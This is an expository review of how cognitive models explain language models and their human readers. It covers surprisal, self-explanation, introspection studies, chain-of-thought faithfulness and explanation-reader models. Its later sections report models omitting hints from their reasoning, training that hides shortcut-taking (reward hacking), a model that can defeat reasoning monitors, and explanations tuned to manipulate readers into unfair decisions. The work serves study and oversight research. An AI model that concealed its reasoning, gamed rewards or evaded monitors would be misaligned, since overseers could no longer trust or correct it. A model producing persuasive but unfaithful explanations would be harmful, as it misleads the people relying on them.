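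This is a good reply to the claim that language models cannot understand beliefs, since a calculator can add without doing it the way a child does. But it doesn't help anyone who wants to explain the model's answers with a theory of how humans track beliefs. If the model tracks beliefs in some other way, that theory is wrong about the model, and researchers have to find out how the model does it. They also have to test their explanation, because otherwise they could excuse any failure by saying that the model thinks differently.

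### What a model of human language would need

Philosophers and linguists who ask whether a language model could explain human language have set out in detail what a match with people would involve. In *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, Haruto Suzuki and Saku Sugawara use a two-condition standard that Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed in 2024. The standard revises Kaplan and Craver's mapping requirement to allow for models that leave out physical details.

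The condition on behaviour, called predictively adequate runnable abstraction, requires the model to take the same type of input as people, carry out tasks that involve the ability in question, and predict a broad range of what people do, including their mistakes. The condition on internal structure is called transform similarity. No two brains match neuron for neuron, so neuroscientists relate activity in one to activity in another by a mathematical transformation, such as a linear one. The model must match the brain under the same kind of transformation. This restriction prevents researchers from using a mapping so flexible that it creates the match itself, as Sutter and colleagues did with untrained networks.

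Some networks that recognise objects in images come close to meeting both conditions. They make errors similar to those of people and other primates. Their early layers best predict activity in an early visual area of the brain, and their later layers best predict activity in later visual areas.

Suzuki and Sugawara argue that it is too early to say the same of language models. These models handle grammar well, but they do not predict some of the difficulties people have in reading, and they learn from thousands of times more words than a child hears. The evidence from the brain is also uncertain. In 2021 Schrimpf and colleagues found that transformers' activations could predict people's brain activity as they processed sentences, but even untrained transformers could predict it to some extent. A later reanalysis by Feghhi and colleagues attributed much of the match to simple features such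 as sentence length and word position. Neuroscientists also have not agreed on a sequence of stages in language processing to compare with a network's layers.

NeuroCogMap adds some evidence of a match. Its parcels predicted the brain activity of people listening to stories somewhat better than ordinary language-model features did, with an average correlation of 0.41 compared with 0.37. But a higher correlation can't show that the network follows the same steps as the brain, because there is no agreed account of what those steps are.

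Ladyman and Nefdt argue in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?* that a scientific model can be good without representing causes or mechanisms. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe could still predict the positions of the planets accurately. Similarly, a language model may capture which sentences are possible or likely in a language, even if people produce them differently. This is a reasonable defence of language models as models of language, but explaining how speakers process a sentence still requires the mechanism.

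### Surprisal and reading times

People tend to read unexpected words more slowly. Psycholinguists measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, −log p(word | preceding words), which is also a language model's training loss at a single position. If a model gives "Tupelo" a probability of 0.9 after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", the word's surprisal is 0.1. A reader who doesn't know where Presley was born might give it a probability of 0.01, for a surprisal of 4.6, and pause at the word.

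Early studies found that language models that predicted the next word better also accounted for reading times better. Oh and Linzen explain in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that this relationship has reversed since about 2022. Once models pass a certain accuracy, further improvements make them fit human readers less well. Oh and Linzen think this is because the models have stored facts that most readers don't know and can retrieve words from thousands of words earlier in a text.

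Several findings support this explanation. Language models predict proper names much better than people do, and the gap is wider for larger models. Models can also predict the second occurrence of a repeated passage almost perfectly, which people cannot do. They also process sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" turns out to be a verb, more easily than people do. Most of this evidence is correlational, so Oh and Linzen propose experiments that measure what readers know and remember as well as how fast they read.

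As a remedy, they suggest giving language models a more human memory. Engineers could make earlier words harder to retrieve, remove facts that most readers don't know, or return to recurrent networks, which have to compress earlier text. They could also train models on less text, or train them to spread probability over words with similar meanings, since a reader who doesn't know Presley's birthplace still expects the name of a city. In several studies, limiting models' access to earlier words has improved their fit with reading times.

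Even if a language model's predictions fit people's well, the model may reach them by a different process. In *surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) compared three small transformers with people's guesses about how sentences would end. The final predictions of GPT-2 and Pythia-160M were very similar (correlation 0.92). To see how each model arrived at them, the researchers applied its last step, which turns vectors into word probabilities, to the vectors from earlier layers. In Pythia, the probabilities of the words people had guessed rose gradually from layer to layer. In GPT-2, they changed sharply at the end. This method shows when a prediction becomes readable, which may differ from when the network computes it. The researchers also suspect that the geometry of Pythia's embeddings explains much of the difference between the two models. Still, the result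 is a reason not to treat two models as the same theory of reading just because their predictions agree.

### Predicting and explaining people's decisions

The most ambitious attempt to model people with a language model is probably Centaur, which Binz and colleagues published in 2025. They fine-tuned an existing language model on people's responses in psychology experiments, computing the next-token loss only on the tokens that recorded those responses. Training on human data matters because, as Ku and colleagues report, language models otherwise predict that people will choose more rationally than they do. Centaur predicts behaviour better than specialised cognitive models, but critics object that it doesn't explain that behaviour. The psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman, for example, argue that understanding the mind takes more than matching behaviour.

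Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, tried to provide the missing explanation. Their data consisted of choices such as one between $27 for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92. They trained a language model to write out its reasoning and then predict what percentage of people would choose each option. The closer the prediction was to the real figure, the higher the reward. If 71% of people took a gamble and the model predicted 60%, the main reward was 0.89.

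The trained model predicted choices about as accurately as one trained the way Centaur was. It also wrote sensible reasons, such as comparisons of average payoffs and remarks about people's dislike of risk. To check whether the reasons depended on the data, Zhu and colleagues replaced the human choices with those of a simulated chooser that always took the option with the higher average payoff, and the reasons changed to match.

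Wang (2026) argues in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* that such results do not yet explain decisions. Wang distinguishes between predicting a decision, giving a plausible rationale for it, and explaining it, which requires evidence that the account describes what produced the decision. A system could predict choices from statistical patterns and then add convincing psychological language. The reasons in the gambling study are better evidence than such added language, because the researchers rewarded the model for predictions that followed from its written reasoning. But those reasons may not describe the network's computation, and even if they do, people might decide in another way.

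Wang says that to get credit for an explanation, researchers should specify what they claim to explain, rule out weaker alternatives, choose a test suited to the claim, and limit their conclusion to what they tested. To test the claim that people reject a gamble because they fear losses, for example, an experimenter could describe the same payoffs once as gains and once as losses. The claim predicts when people's choices should change, while a system that only invents reasons after the fact would have no basis for that prediction.

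### Human models as a source of hypotheses

Wang's distinction is just as useful for explaining a language model's decisions. Murthy and colleagues estimated weights that summarise and predict a model's choice of words. Dual-process theory offers a plausible rationale for a model's content effects. The shared direction for truth and validity is closer to an explanation, because changing a model's activations along that direction changed its judgements.

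A cognitive model of a network can be true without resembling any process in people. The induction procedure is one of the best-supported accounts of how transformers work, and it helps them copy long passages from earlier in a text far more accurately than a reader could. A researcher who considered only human-like procedures might never have looked for it. Even when a network's average judgments resemble people's, the resemblance doesn't show which process produced them, since the Bayesian Sampler and its rival describe different processes but predict the same average judgments.

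Psychology is still a good place to look for candidates. Bertolazzi and colleagues chose to compare truth and validity, out of the thousands of concepts a network might represent, because of research on human bias. Networks can also help improve models of human thought. Sun and colleagues studied a task in which people make two choices in a row and can either plan ahead or repeat what was rewarded before. For participants whose choices a language model predicted better than the standard cognitive model did, they used the active parcels to suggest what the standard model lacked, such as switches between strategies. The revised model fitted two new sets of human data slightly better than the standard one, and better than a revision based on behaviour alone.

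A bank that used a language model to assess applicants' letters could start from human psychology in the same way. Content effects suggest that the model might accept a weak argument for a loan if its conclusion sounded believable. The bank could test this by pairing equally weak arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions. If the model treated the two groups differently, an engineer could look for overlap between the network's representations of truth and validity, and check whether separating them removed the difference. If the difference remained, the error would resemble the human one but have some other cause.

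## Explanations that language models give of themselves

Another way to find out how a language model reached an answer is to ask it. If the reply were reliable, researchers would have a cognitive model in plain words and would not need to search the network for one. But a false reply can read exactly like a true one, so the reply needs testing as much as any other hypothesis about the network.

### Sarkar's argument

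Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that when a user asks a model why it gave an answer, the reply is not an explanation. The reply is "simply another execution of the language model", in which the model predicts text that suits the request, just as it did the first time. A real explanation of the mechanism would draw on the weights, activations or training data behind the first answer, but Sarkar holds that the model has no access to this information when it writes the reply.

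Sarkar's examples include the New York lawyers who submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that the case was real and could be found in legal databases. This answer came from the same model that had invented the cases, and was no more reliable. LIME has many faults, but it at least runs the classifier on altered inputs and measures how the output changes.

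Sarkar is right that explaining is another run of the model, but the claim about access is too strong for a transformer. Attention reads the vectors that the network computed at earlier positions, and these contain intermediate results as well as information about the words. A model that has just answered a question can therefore, in principle, use some of its earlier computation when it explains the answer. But each layer reads only what had reached the same layer at earlier positions, so a result that first appeared in a late layer is available only to still later layers. The network also cannot inspect its own weights. Experiments are needed to find out how much of this access a network uses when it explains itself.

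### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case that fits Sarkar's conclusion. The company's researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit and works like a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer.

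When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it said that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, as children learn to do at school. This explanation is plausible, and it justifies the answer well because anyone can follow the steps and check the sum, but it does not faithfully describe how the model got the answer.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to compute them internally without such a guide. The training objective makes this likely. People usually explain addition by describing carrying, so a description of carrying has a low next-word loss, and the loss does not depend on whether the description matches the network's own steps.

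The entry for 6 and 9 was also active when the model predicted the publication year of volume 36 of a journal, which meant adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced this entry with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The network therefore uses the table, but this swap alone does not rule out carrying, because 9 plus 9 also carries a 1. A better test would insert the entry for 1 and 3 while the model adds 36 and 59. A network that carried would lose the carried 1 and answer 84. A network using the two parallel paths would still estimate a sum near 92 but get 4 as the last digit, so it should answer 94.

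### Can a model report its internal states?

A model that wrongly describes how it adds may still report other internal states correctly. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests such reports with concept injection. Researchers choose a concept, add a pattern of activity that represents it to a model's activations, and ask the model about its internal state. They therefore know what a correct report would be. The paper finds that models can answer accurately "in some circumstances", but warns that models often make up claims about their mental states and that injection puts a model in an unnatural condition.

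If an injected concept makes a model write oddly about bread, the model could infer from its own sentences that the concept was bread, without access to its internal states. *Latent Introspection* (2026) rules this out. Its researchers fixed the wording of the first turn of a conversation, injected a concept while the model processed that turn, and removed the injection before asking about it. The transcript was therefore identical with and without the injection, but under some prompts the answers still carried information about which concept the researchers had injected. That information must have come from the vectors that the network had computed earlier. This is direct evidence against Sarkar's claim that such access is impossible.

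However, *Latent Introspection* claims only that the injected representation persists and that later processing uses it. This could happen without the network representing the fact that it is in that state, just as a person might say "bread" because bread is on her mind without noticing that it is.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) sets stricter criteria for calling a report introspective. The report must be accurate, and changing the internal state must change the report. That influence must stay inside the network, and the report must come from a representation of the state rather than a direct translation of the state into words. The researchers changed hidden states while keeping the visible text the same, and found that the reports depended on the changes. They think their results support a functional form of metacognition, in which the network processes information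 about its own state before it answers. The evidence is strongest for causal dependence, because the researchers controlled the states directly.

But naming a concept is much easier than describing a procedure. To apply the same standard to addition, researchers would have to change how a network adds and see whether its description of the method changed too. If the network described carrying both before and after the change, its description would not depend on how it adds.

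### How well people explain themselves

People also give wrong reasons for what they do. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four pairs of stockings and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when the researchers asked. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with common theories about what causes it, so an outside observer would give the same explanation. Claude's description of carrying is a good example, since anyone who had never looked inside the network would have guessed it.

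Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues demonstrated a related effect, choice blindness, in 2005. They showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. In some trials, they secretly handed over the rejected photograph and asked the person to explain the choice. Most people did not notice the switch, and some explained their choice by citing details that only the rejected face had.

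These experiments do not make a language model's explanation more reliable. Cognitive scientists treat even people's explanations as behaviour that a cognitive model has to account for, not as cognitive models themselves. The comparison does show that explanations can be useful without describing a mechanism, and Sarkar notes that useful everyday explanations rarely describe one. If a language model writes a spreadsheet formula, for example, the user mostly needs to know what the formula does. The model can explain that, and the user can check it by trying the formula. Sarkar therefore recommends that chatbots offer arguments for and against an answer, with a warning that these do not explain how the model produced it.

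Psychologists generally trust what people say while solving a problem more than what they say about it afterwards. The closest equivalent in a language model is the chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. The model takes this text as input when it produces the answer, so the text can influence the answer, whereas an explanation written afterwards cannot.

### Hints that change the answer

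Researchers test written reasoning much as the stockings experiment tested shoppers. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one of the options. If the model switches to that option, the hint has probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025 Chen and colleagues found that the reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

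*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models with publicly available weights. It used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, including the opinion of a supposed authority and an answer hidden in the question's metadata, for a total of 41,832 runs. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of cases for Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

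The exact percentages are uncertain because deciding whether a text acknowledges a hint requires judgment. Young reports that three automatic methods for classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. On hints that appeal to a model's tendency to please, some of the methods agreed hardly more than they would have by chance. The large differences between models are therefore more credible than the small ones.

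How often models appear to acknowledge a hint also depends on which text researchers examine. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but about 28.6% of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the two texts in 10,506 cases from the same data and found that they diverged in 55.4%. The rate was 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Young takes the gap as a sign that models systematically suppress the acknowledgment. A simpler possibility is that a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning, including the hint. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

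Reasoning that omits a hint may also be incomplete rather than false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) tests this by sampling many reasoning texts for the same question. Its measure, faithful@k, rises if taking more samples (k) turns up mentions of the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the measure came close to 0.9 at 16 samples for the small model gemma-3-4b-it, but stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. For hints in the metadata or in a pattern of black squares, more samples made little difference.

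The result for the professor's opinion suggests that the model could put the hint into words but often did not. This is little comfort to someone who reads a single explanation. If each text had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 would do so is:

1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

A score near 0.9 is therefore compatible with a model that omits the hint about seven times out of eight.

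### Reasoning backwards from a hint

A hint can also shape the reasoning itself. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The model could not calculate this cosine directly. When the user suggested that the answer was 4, the model divided 4 by 5 internally and wrote 0.8 as the value of the cosine. The written steps ran from the cosine to the answer, but the model had worked backwards from the suggested answer to the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggestion, the steps changed to lead to the new number. By contrast, when an easier problem required the square root of 64, the model found 8 whatever the user suggested.

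A reader could not have told from the text alone which of these calculations the model had really done. Researchers without access to a network's activations can change the text and see whether the answer changes. Agarwal and colleagues describe two such tests from a 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues. In one, the researchers cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately. In the other, they inserted mistakes into the reasoning. If the answer stays the same, the model may have settled on it before writing the reasoning or, in the second test, may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. If the answer changes, it depends on the text, but the model may still not have done the calculations the text describes. In the cosine problem, the model could use the false value of 0.8 in the next step even though it had not calculated a cosine.

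*Thought Branches* (2025) proposes resampling the rest of a model's reasoning from different points. If a hint acts early, for example by changing how the model first frames the question, the hinted answer should become much more likely after the opening sentences. If the hint's influence builds up gradually, the probability should rise a little with each sentence. This method can locate the influence even when no sentence mentions the hint.

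### What happens when training acts on the reasoning

Training can make written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates this effect from a small training run, separate from its production models, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The analysis looked at shortcuts, which are ways of getting a high score without doing the task properly. According to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

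Anyone judging the run by its written reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking when it was growing. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the decline in mentions, although one small run cannot show how large the effect would be in a leading model.

The cause was probably similar to that of ChatGPT's goblins, with training favouring reasoning that did not mention shortcuts. Google avoids training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning, or using the monitors' output as a training signal, according to the report quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*.

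Google still considers these monitors one of its most effective techniques, which is consistent with the results on hints. A monitor is useful if the text shows signs of misbehaviour often enough, so it can still catch many shortcuts if a model mentions 64% of them. But an explanation of a particular answer has to be right about that answer, and a reader cannot tell whether it leaves out a shortcut, as happens in the other 36% of cases.

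### When written reasoning is evidence of the process

Written reasoning is the best evidence of how a network reached an answer when the network could not have reached it without writing. A transformer passes each vector through a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of consecutive steps before it produces a token. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Suppose a bank asks a language model to process 300 transactions, where each fee depends on the balance after the previous transaction. If the model can't do this without writing out the balances, and changing one written balance changes the later ones as it should, the written balances are part of the calculation.

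Even then, the text describes the process only in outline. It may list every balance without showing how the network calculated any of them, and the network could do each addition through parallel paths like those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In Cummins's functional analysis, the text can show how a complex ability breaks down into simpler ones, but not how the network carries out the simplest. The words may also not mean what they seem to mean. Young cites research by Roger and Greenblatt showing that language models can encode reasoning in text that people cannot interpret.

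Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) say in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the ability to monitor a model through its reasoning is imperfect and may be fragile. Recent results support this. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that base models that predict text better, and some changes in network design, improve performance without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. OpenAI expects both trends to make more intelligent models harder to monitor. A task that forces one model to write out its steps may therefore not force its successor to, so researchers have to repeat the test for each model. According to thezvi, Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning, but doing so hurts its performance on hard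 tasks. This suggests that hard tasks still provide better evidence than easy ones.

Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) add a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. This stage uses no monitor, so it does not train the model to evade one. It improved monitoring in all three models they tested whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, in one case because of training against a monitor. In models without this problem, it also made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

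Reasoning can let a reader predict a model's answer without describing how the network reached it. A text that stated the answer at the start would predict the output perfectly but contain none of the steps. Similarly, a description of carrying the one gives 95 for 36 plus 59, even if the network used a different method. To test whether this kind of training makes reasoning more faithful, researchers could apply it to a model whose method of addition they already know, then check whether the model describes that method more accurately.

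## Models of the person who reads the explanation

How well a description helps someone predict a system also depends on the reader. A cognitive model of the reader describes how a person gets from an explanation to a belief about the system. If the model is accurate, designers can use it to estimate what people will conclude from a chart or a sentence before showing it to anyone.

Miller (2017) complained in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers mostly relied on their own intuitions about good explanations. He surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to each other and found that people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. The applicant in the bank example might ask why the bank refused her instead of accepting her, or why it refused her but accepted her brother, and the two questions can have different answers. People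 also expect one or two causes rather than a complete list, and they find causes more satisfying than statistics.

These findings help a designer choose what to include in an explanation, but they don't predict what a reader will infer from it. *See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an explanation's legibility from its readability and its interpretability. A reader may see every bar in a chart clearly and know what the bars stand for, but not know enough about the subject to connect them to the system.

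### How people read a highlighted image

The first theory to predict such inferences with a tested formula was probably that of Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*. They studied saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a classifier. On their theory, a reader begins by assuming that the classifier would label the image as she would. She then compares the map with the region that she would point to herself to justify each label. The closer the match, the more she believes that the classifier chose that label:

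P(label | map, image) ∝ P(label | image) × e^(−λ(1 − s))

P(label | image) is her belief before she sees the map. The similarity s is 1 if the map and her own region have the same pattern and 0 if they do not overlap. λ determines how quickly her belief falls as s decreases. The exponential form comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who found that people generalise less from one thing to another as the two become less alike.

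Suppose the label could be "toaster" or "quill", and the reader initially gives "quill" a probability of 30%. The map has a similarity of 0.8 to the region she would highlight for a quill and 0.2 to the one for a toaster. If λ is 4, the map multiplies the odds of "quill" by e^2.4, or about 11, and her belief rises to 83%. (These numbers are invented.)

Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 images, 59 of which the classifier, ResNet-50, had mislabelled. Participants chose which of two labels they thought the classifier had given. One group of 41 people chose without seeing the maps, and their answers provided the starting beliefs. Another 46 people chose with the maps. Two more groups, of 65 and 72 people, drew on the images to show which regions they would highlight themselves. Across the images, the theory's predictions correlated at 0.86 with people's actual accuracy, although the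 researchers adjusted only one number, λ, to fit the answers.

Without maps, people expected the classifier to give the correct label in 73% of trials. The maps helped people notice the classifier's mistakes but made their guesses worse for 33 of the 89 images. The theory predicted the overall pattern of when maps helped and when they hurt, without using any information about whether the classifier was right.

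Part of the 0.86 must come from the starting beliefs, which the researchers had measured on the same images. The comparisons they planned in advance are better evidence. In these, the full theory predicted answers better than a version that ignored the maps, and better than two versions with less realistic assumptions about similarity. But the theory is not yet an easy substitute for a user study, because someone has to collect drawings for every new image.

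### Rules or weights

Other explanations require the reader to work something out. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) compared two common kinds. The reader either multiplies each of a case's attributes by a weight and adds the results, or follows rules in the form of a decision tree. Both kinds described a small neural network that used six attributes to sort wines by quality or mushrooms by edibility.

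The researchers first asked 24 students to think aloud during two tasks. In the forward task, they predicted the network's output. In the counterfactual task, they changed one attribute to try to reverse the output. The researchers identified seven strategies:

| Task | Explanation | What the reader does |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Weights | Multiplies and adds roughly |
| Forward | Weights | Judges by eye whether influential values are high or low, and remembers which way each one counts |
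| Forward | Rules | Follows the tree from question to question |
| Counterfactual | Weights | Calculates how far an attribute has to move |
| Counterfactual | Weights | Guesses how far to move an influential attribute |
| Counterfactual | Rules | Moves an attribute across one of the tree's thresholds |
| Counterfactual | Either | Repeats a change from an earlier case |

They then built these strategies into a cognitive model called CoXAM. Its simulated reader keeps weights, thresholds and earlier changes in a single memory, which follows the cognitive architecture ACT-R. Each item in memory has an activation:

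activation = ln(Σⱼ 1/√tⱼ) − mismatches + noise

Here tⱼ is the time since the reader's jth use of the item, and "mismatches" is the number of ways the item differs from what she is trying to recall. If she used a weight twice, 4 and 25 seconds ago, its activation is ln(0.5 + 0.2), or about −0.4, ignoring the other terms. A threshold she saw once, 100 seconds ago, has an activation of about −2.3. If recall requires an activation of at least −1, she remembers only the weight. A decision tree is especially hard to use from memory because she must recall the right attribute, threshold and branch at every step.

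The simulated reader chooses a strategy by weighing its usefulness against the time it takes:

value = probability of success − γ × expected time

The number γ is how much each second lowers a strategy's value. On the wine data, CoXAM estimated that following the tree took 9.1 seconds and judging weights by eye took 11.1 seconds. Suppose the tree gives the right answer 72% of the time, the weights give it 75% of the time, and γ is 0.02. The values are about 0.54 for the tree and 0.53 for the weights, so the reader follows the tree even though it is slightly less accurate. CoXAM's simulated readers also followed the tree when they had seen both kinds of explanation. For forward tasks, CoXAM also uses the drift-diffusion model to estimate how long the final judgement takes and how often it goes wrong.

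In the main study, 340 people each did 40 forward and 40 counterfactual trials. Another 300 failed a comprehension check, so the results describe only people who understood the instructions. Neither rules nor weights were always the better explanation. With the explanation in view, people correctly predicted the network's output for 78.7% of mushrooms using rules and 65.6% using weights. When the researchers hid the rules, accuracy fell to 63.9% for both mushrooms and wines. Hiding the weights made no significant difference, and people who had learned from weights correctly predicted the output for 72.3% of wines from memory.

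Counterfactual tasks were harder. For wines, people reversed the output in 43.6% of trials with weights and 26.8% with rules. For mushrooms, the difference between weights and rules was not significant. According to CoXAM, people repeated an earlier change in about 43% of the counterfactual trials with rules, a strategy that was quick but the least accurate.

Across 12 conditions, CoXAM's accuracy correlated with people's at 0.91 on forward tasks and 0.72 on counterfactual ones. But the researchers had tuned three parameters to each participant's answers on the same trials, so these figures do not show how well CoXAM would predict new readers' answers. On forward tasks, CoXAM fitted the answers more closely than simpler models, such as one that applied the decision tree with occasional errors. The decision-tree model still scored better in the mushroom condition with rules on a measure that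 penalises extra parameters (47.1 against 52.5, where lower is better).

### Readers who remember earlier cases

In *CoAX*, the same researchers (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) built a separate model for feature attributions, the kind of explanation that LIME produces. These attributions show how strongly each attribute counted for or against an output. The researchers compared them with importance scores, which omit the direction. They interviewed 20 students about their reasoning and then tested 335 people online. The AI systems were small neural networks and classifiers built from many decision trees, and each case had five attributes.

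CoAX simulates a reader who judges a new case by recalling old ones. Each old case counts in proportion to e^(−αd)/√t, where d is its distance from the new case, t is the time since the reader saw it, and α determines how much distance matters. If α is 2, a case at distance 0.5 seen 100 seconds ago counts about 3.7 times as much as one at distance 1.5 seen 25 seconds ago. If these are the reader's only memories and they have different labels, the reader gives the closer case's label a probability of 79%.

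The reader's strategy determines which attributes she compares and whether she uses the explanation. She may compare the same few attributes every time, or the ones the explanation marks as important for the current case. She may add up the evidence for and against a label, or mistakenly look for patterns in the importance scores alone.

Everyone who saw attributions seemed to add them up, except those whose answers looked random. Among people who saw importance scores, only 37% to 39% seemed to do so, and 22% to 35% seemed to ignore the explanation. Removing the direction of each score therefore probably made the explanation harder to use. However, the researchers inferred these strategies from how well CoAX fitted people's answers.

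When participants could see attributions, CoAX typically gave their actual answer a probability of about 73%, compared with 65% for the best baseline, a neural network. But CoAX has more parameters, and two of the three baselines did better than CoAX once the researchers penalised the extra parameters. CoAX did best on both measures when participants saw importance scores and when they had no explanation.

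### The feeling of understanding

CoXAM and CoAX predict what readers can do, which may differ from how well readers think they understand. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers. Participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell, as *Understanding, fast and shallow* recounts. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth, and found that it was stronger for mechanisms than for facts, stories or procedures.

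*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may mistake knowing how to use a device for knowing how its parts work. This mistake is easy to make with chatbots, since people can use them without knowing what happens inside. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may think they know something because they could easily get it from a search engine or an AI.

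Explanations can produce similar overconfidence. In a 2023 study, Warren and colleagues gave people explanations of a system that predicted whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. People were more satisfied with statements such as "John would have been under the limit if he had drunk fewer units" than with "John was over the limit because he drank many units". But both kinds improved people's predictions of the system's output by about the same amount. Anyone who measured only satisfaction would have wrongly concluded that the first kind taught people more.

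People also interpret explanations using what they know about other causes. Suppose a system tells a farmer that his grass would have grown well with fewer weeds. If he knows that his soil is poor, he may discount the weeds as a cause, although both could have contributed. Yang and colleagues' formula includes the reader's expectations about labels but not this kind of causal knowledge, which a similar theory for written explanations would need to add.

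### Predicting what a language model will do

Yang and colleagues studied an image classifier, and CoXAM and CoAX dealt with simple classifiers of tabular data. In a preregistered experiment reported in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people social media feeds ranked by one of 25 algorithms, some of which used language models. Participants received no explanation of the ranking and had to work out the pattern and predict which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher.

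Popowski and colleagues argue that people can predict an algorithm if its underlying concept comes to mind easily, forms a single idea, and matches the person's own understanding of that concept. People predicted even complex algorithms well when all three conditions held, but did little better than chance when one failed. Some simple algorithms, such as counts of particular terms, were hard to predict because people did not think of the right concept.

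The condition about shared meaning nearly guarantees the result, since two judges who apply a concept identically will rank posts identically. The finding that computational complexity need not prevent prediction is more informative. Someone can predict how a language model will rank posts about politics by judging the posts herself, without knowing how the network ranks them. But this method fails where the network doesn't apply a concept as people do. For example, someone who correctly counted a list of 29 letters would usually have been wrong to expect the same answer from the 2023 version of GPT-4.

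None of these studies modelled how people read a language model's written explanations of itself. Bin Rawshan and colleagues leave such explanations to future work. The reader would first have to extract the supposed steps from the text, whereas CoXAM starts from rules and weights that the researchers have already put into a usable form.

### Persuasion without faithfulness

The main objection to grounding explanations in models of the reader is that such models can make an explanation easier to use or more persuasive without making it faithful. Li and Yin (2024) demonstrated this in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They trained a neural network on the decisions of 272 people to predict how someone would respond to a classifier's recommendation and explanation. The network correctly predicted about 65% to 79% of decisions, depending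 on the task.

To produce a manipulated explanation, Li and Yin started with random scores for the attributes or words in a case and adjusted them until their model predicted that the reader would make the decision they wanted. The scores were supposed to add up in favour of the classifier's recommendation, but the procedure did not otherwise use the classifier. In one test, they tried to make people predict that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not.

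In three of four tasks, the manipulated explanations led people to make significantly less fair decisions than explanations from LIME and a similar method called SHAP did. People rated the manipulated and genuine explanations as about equally transparent and useful. Each participant saw only one kind of explanation and so couldn't compare the two, but neither can most people who receive an explanation from a bank. The classifiers were random forests, which combine many decision trees, and versions of BERT fine-tuned to detect bias or toxic language. BERT is a language model, but here it only sorted texts into two classes.

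Li and Yin also used the method to steer people towards decisions that were more likely to be right, and accuracy improved in three of the four tasks. These scores were no more faithful than the harmful ones, because Li and Yin had again fitted them to the reader and not to the classifier's reasoning. This is a problem for anyone who judges explanations by how much they help.

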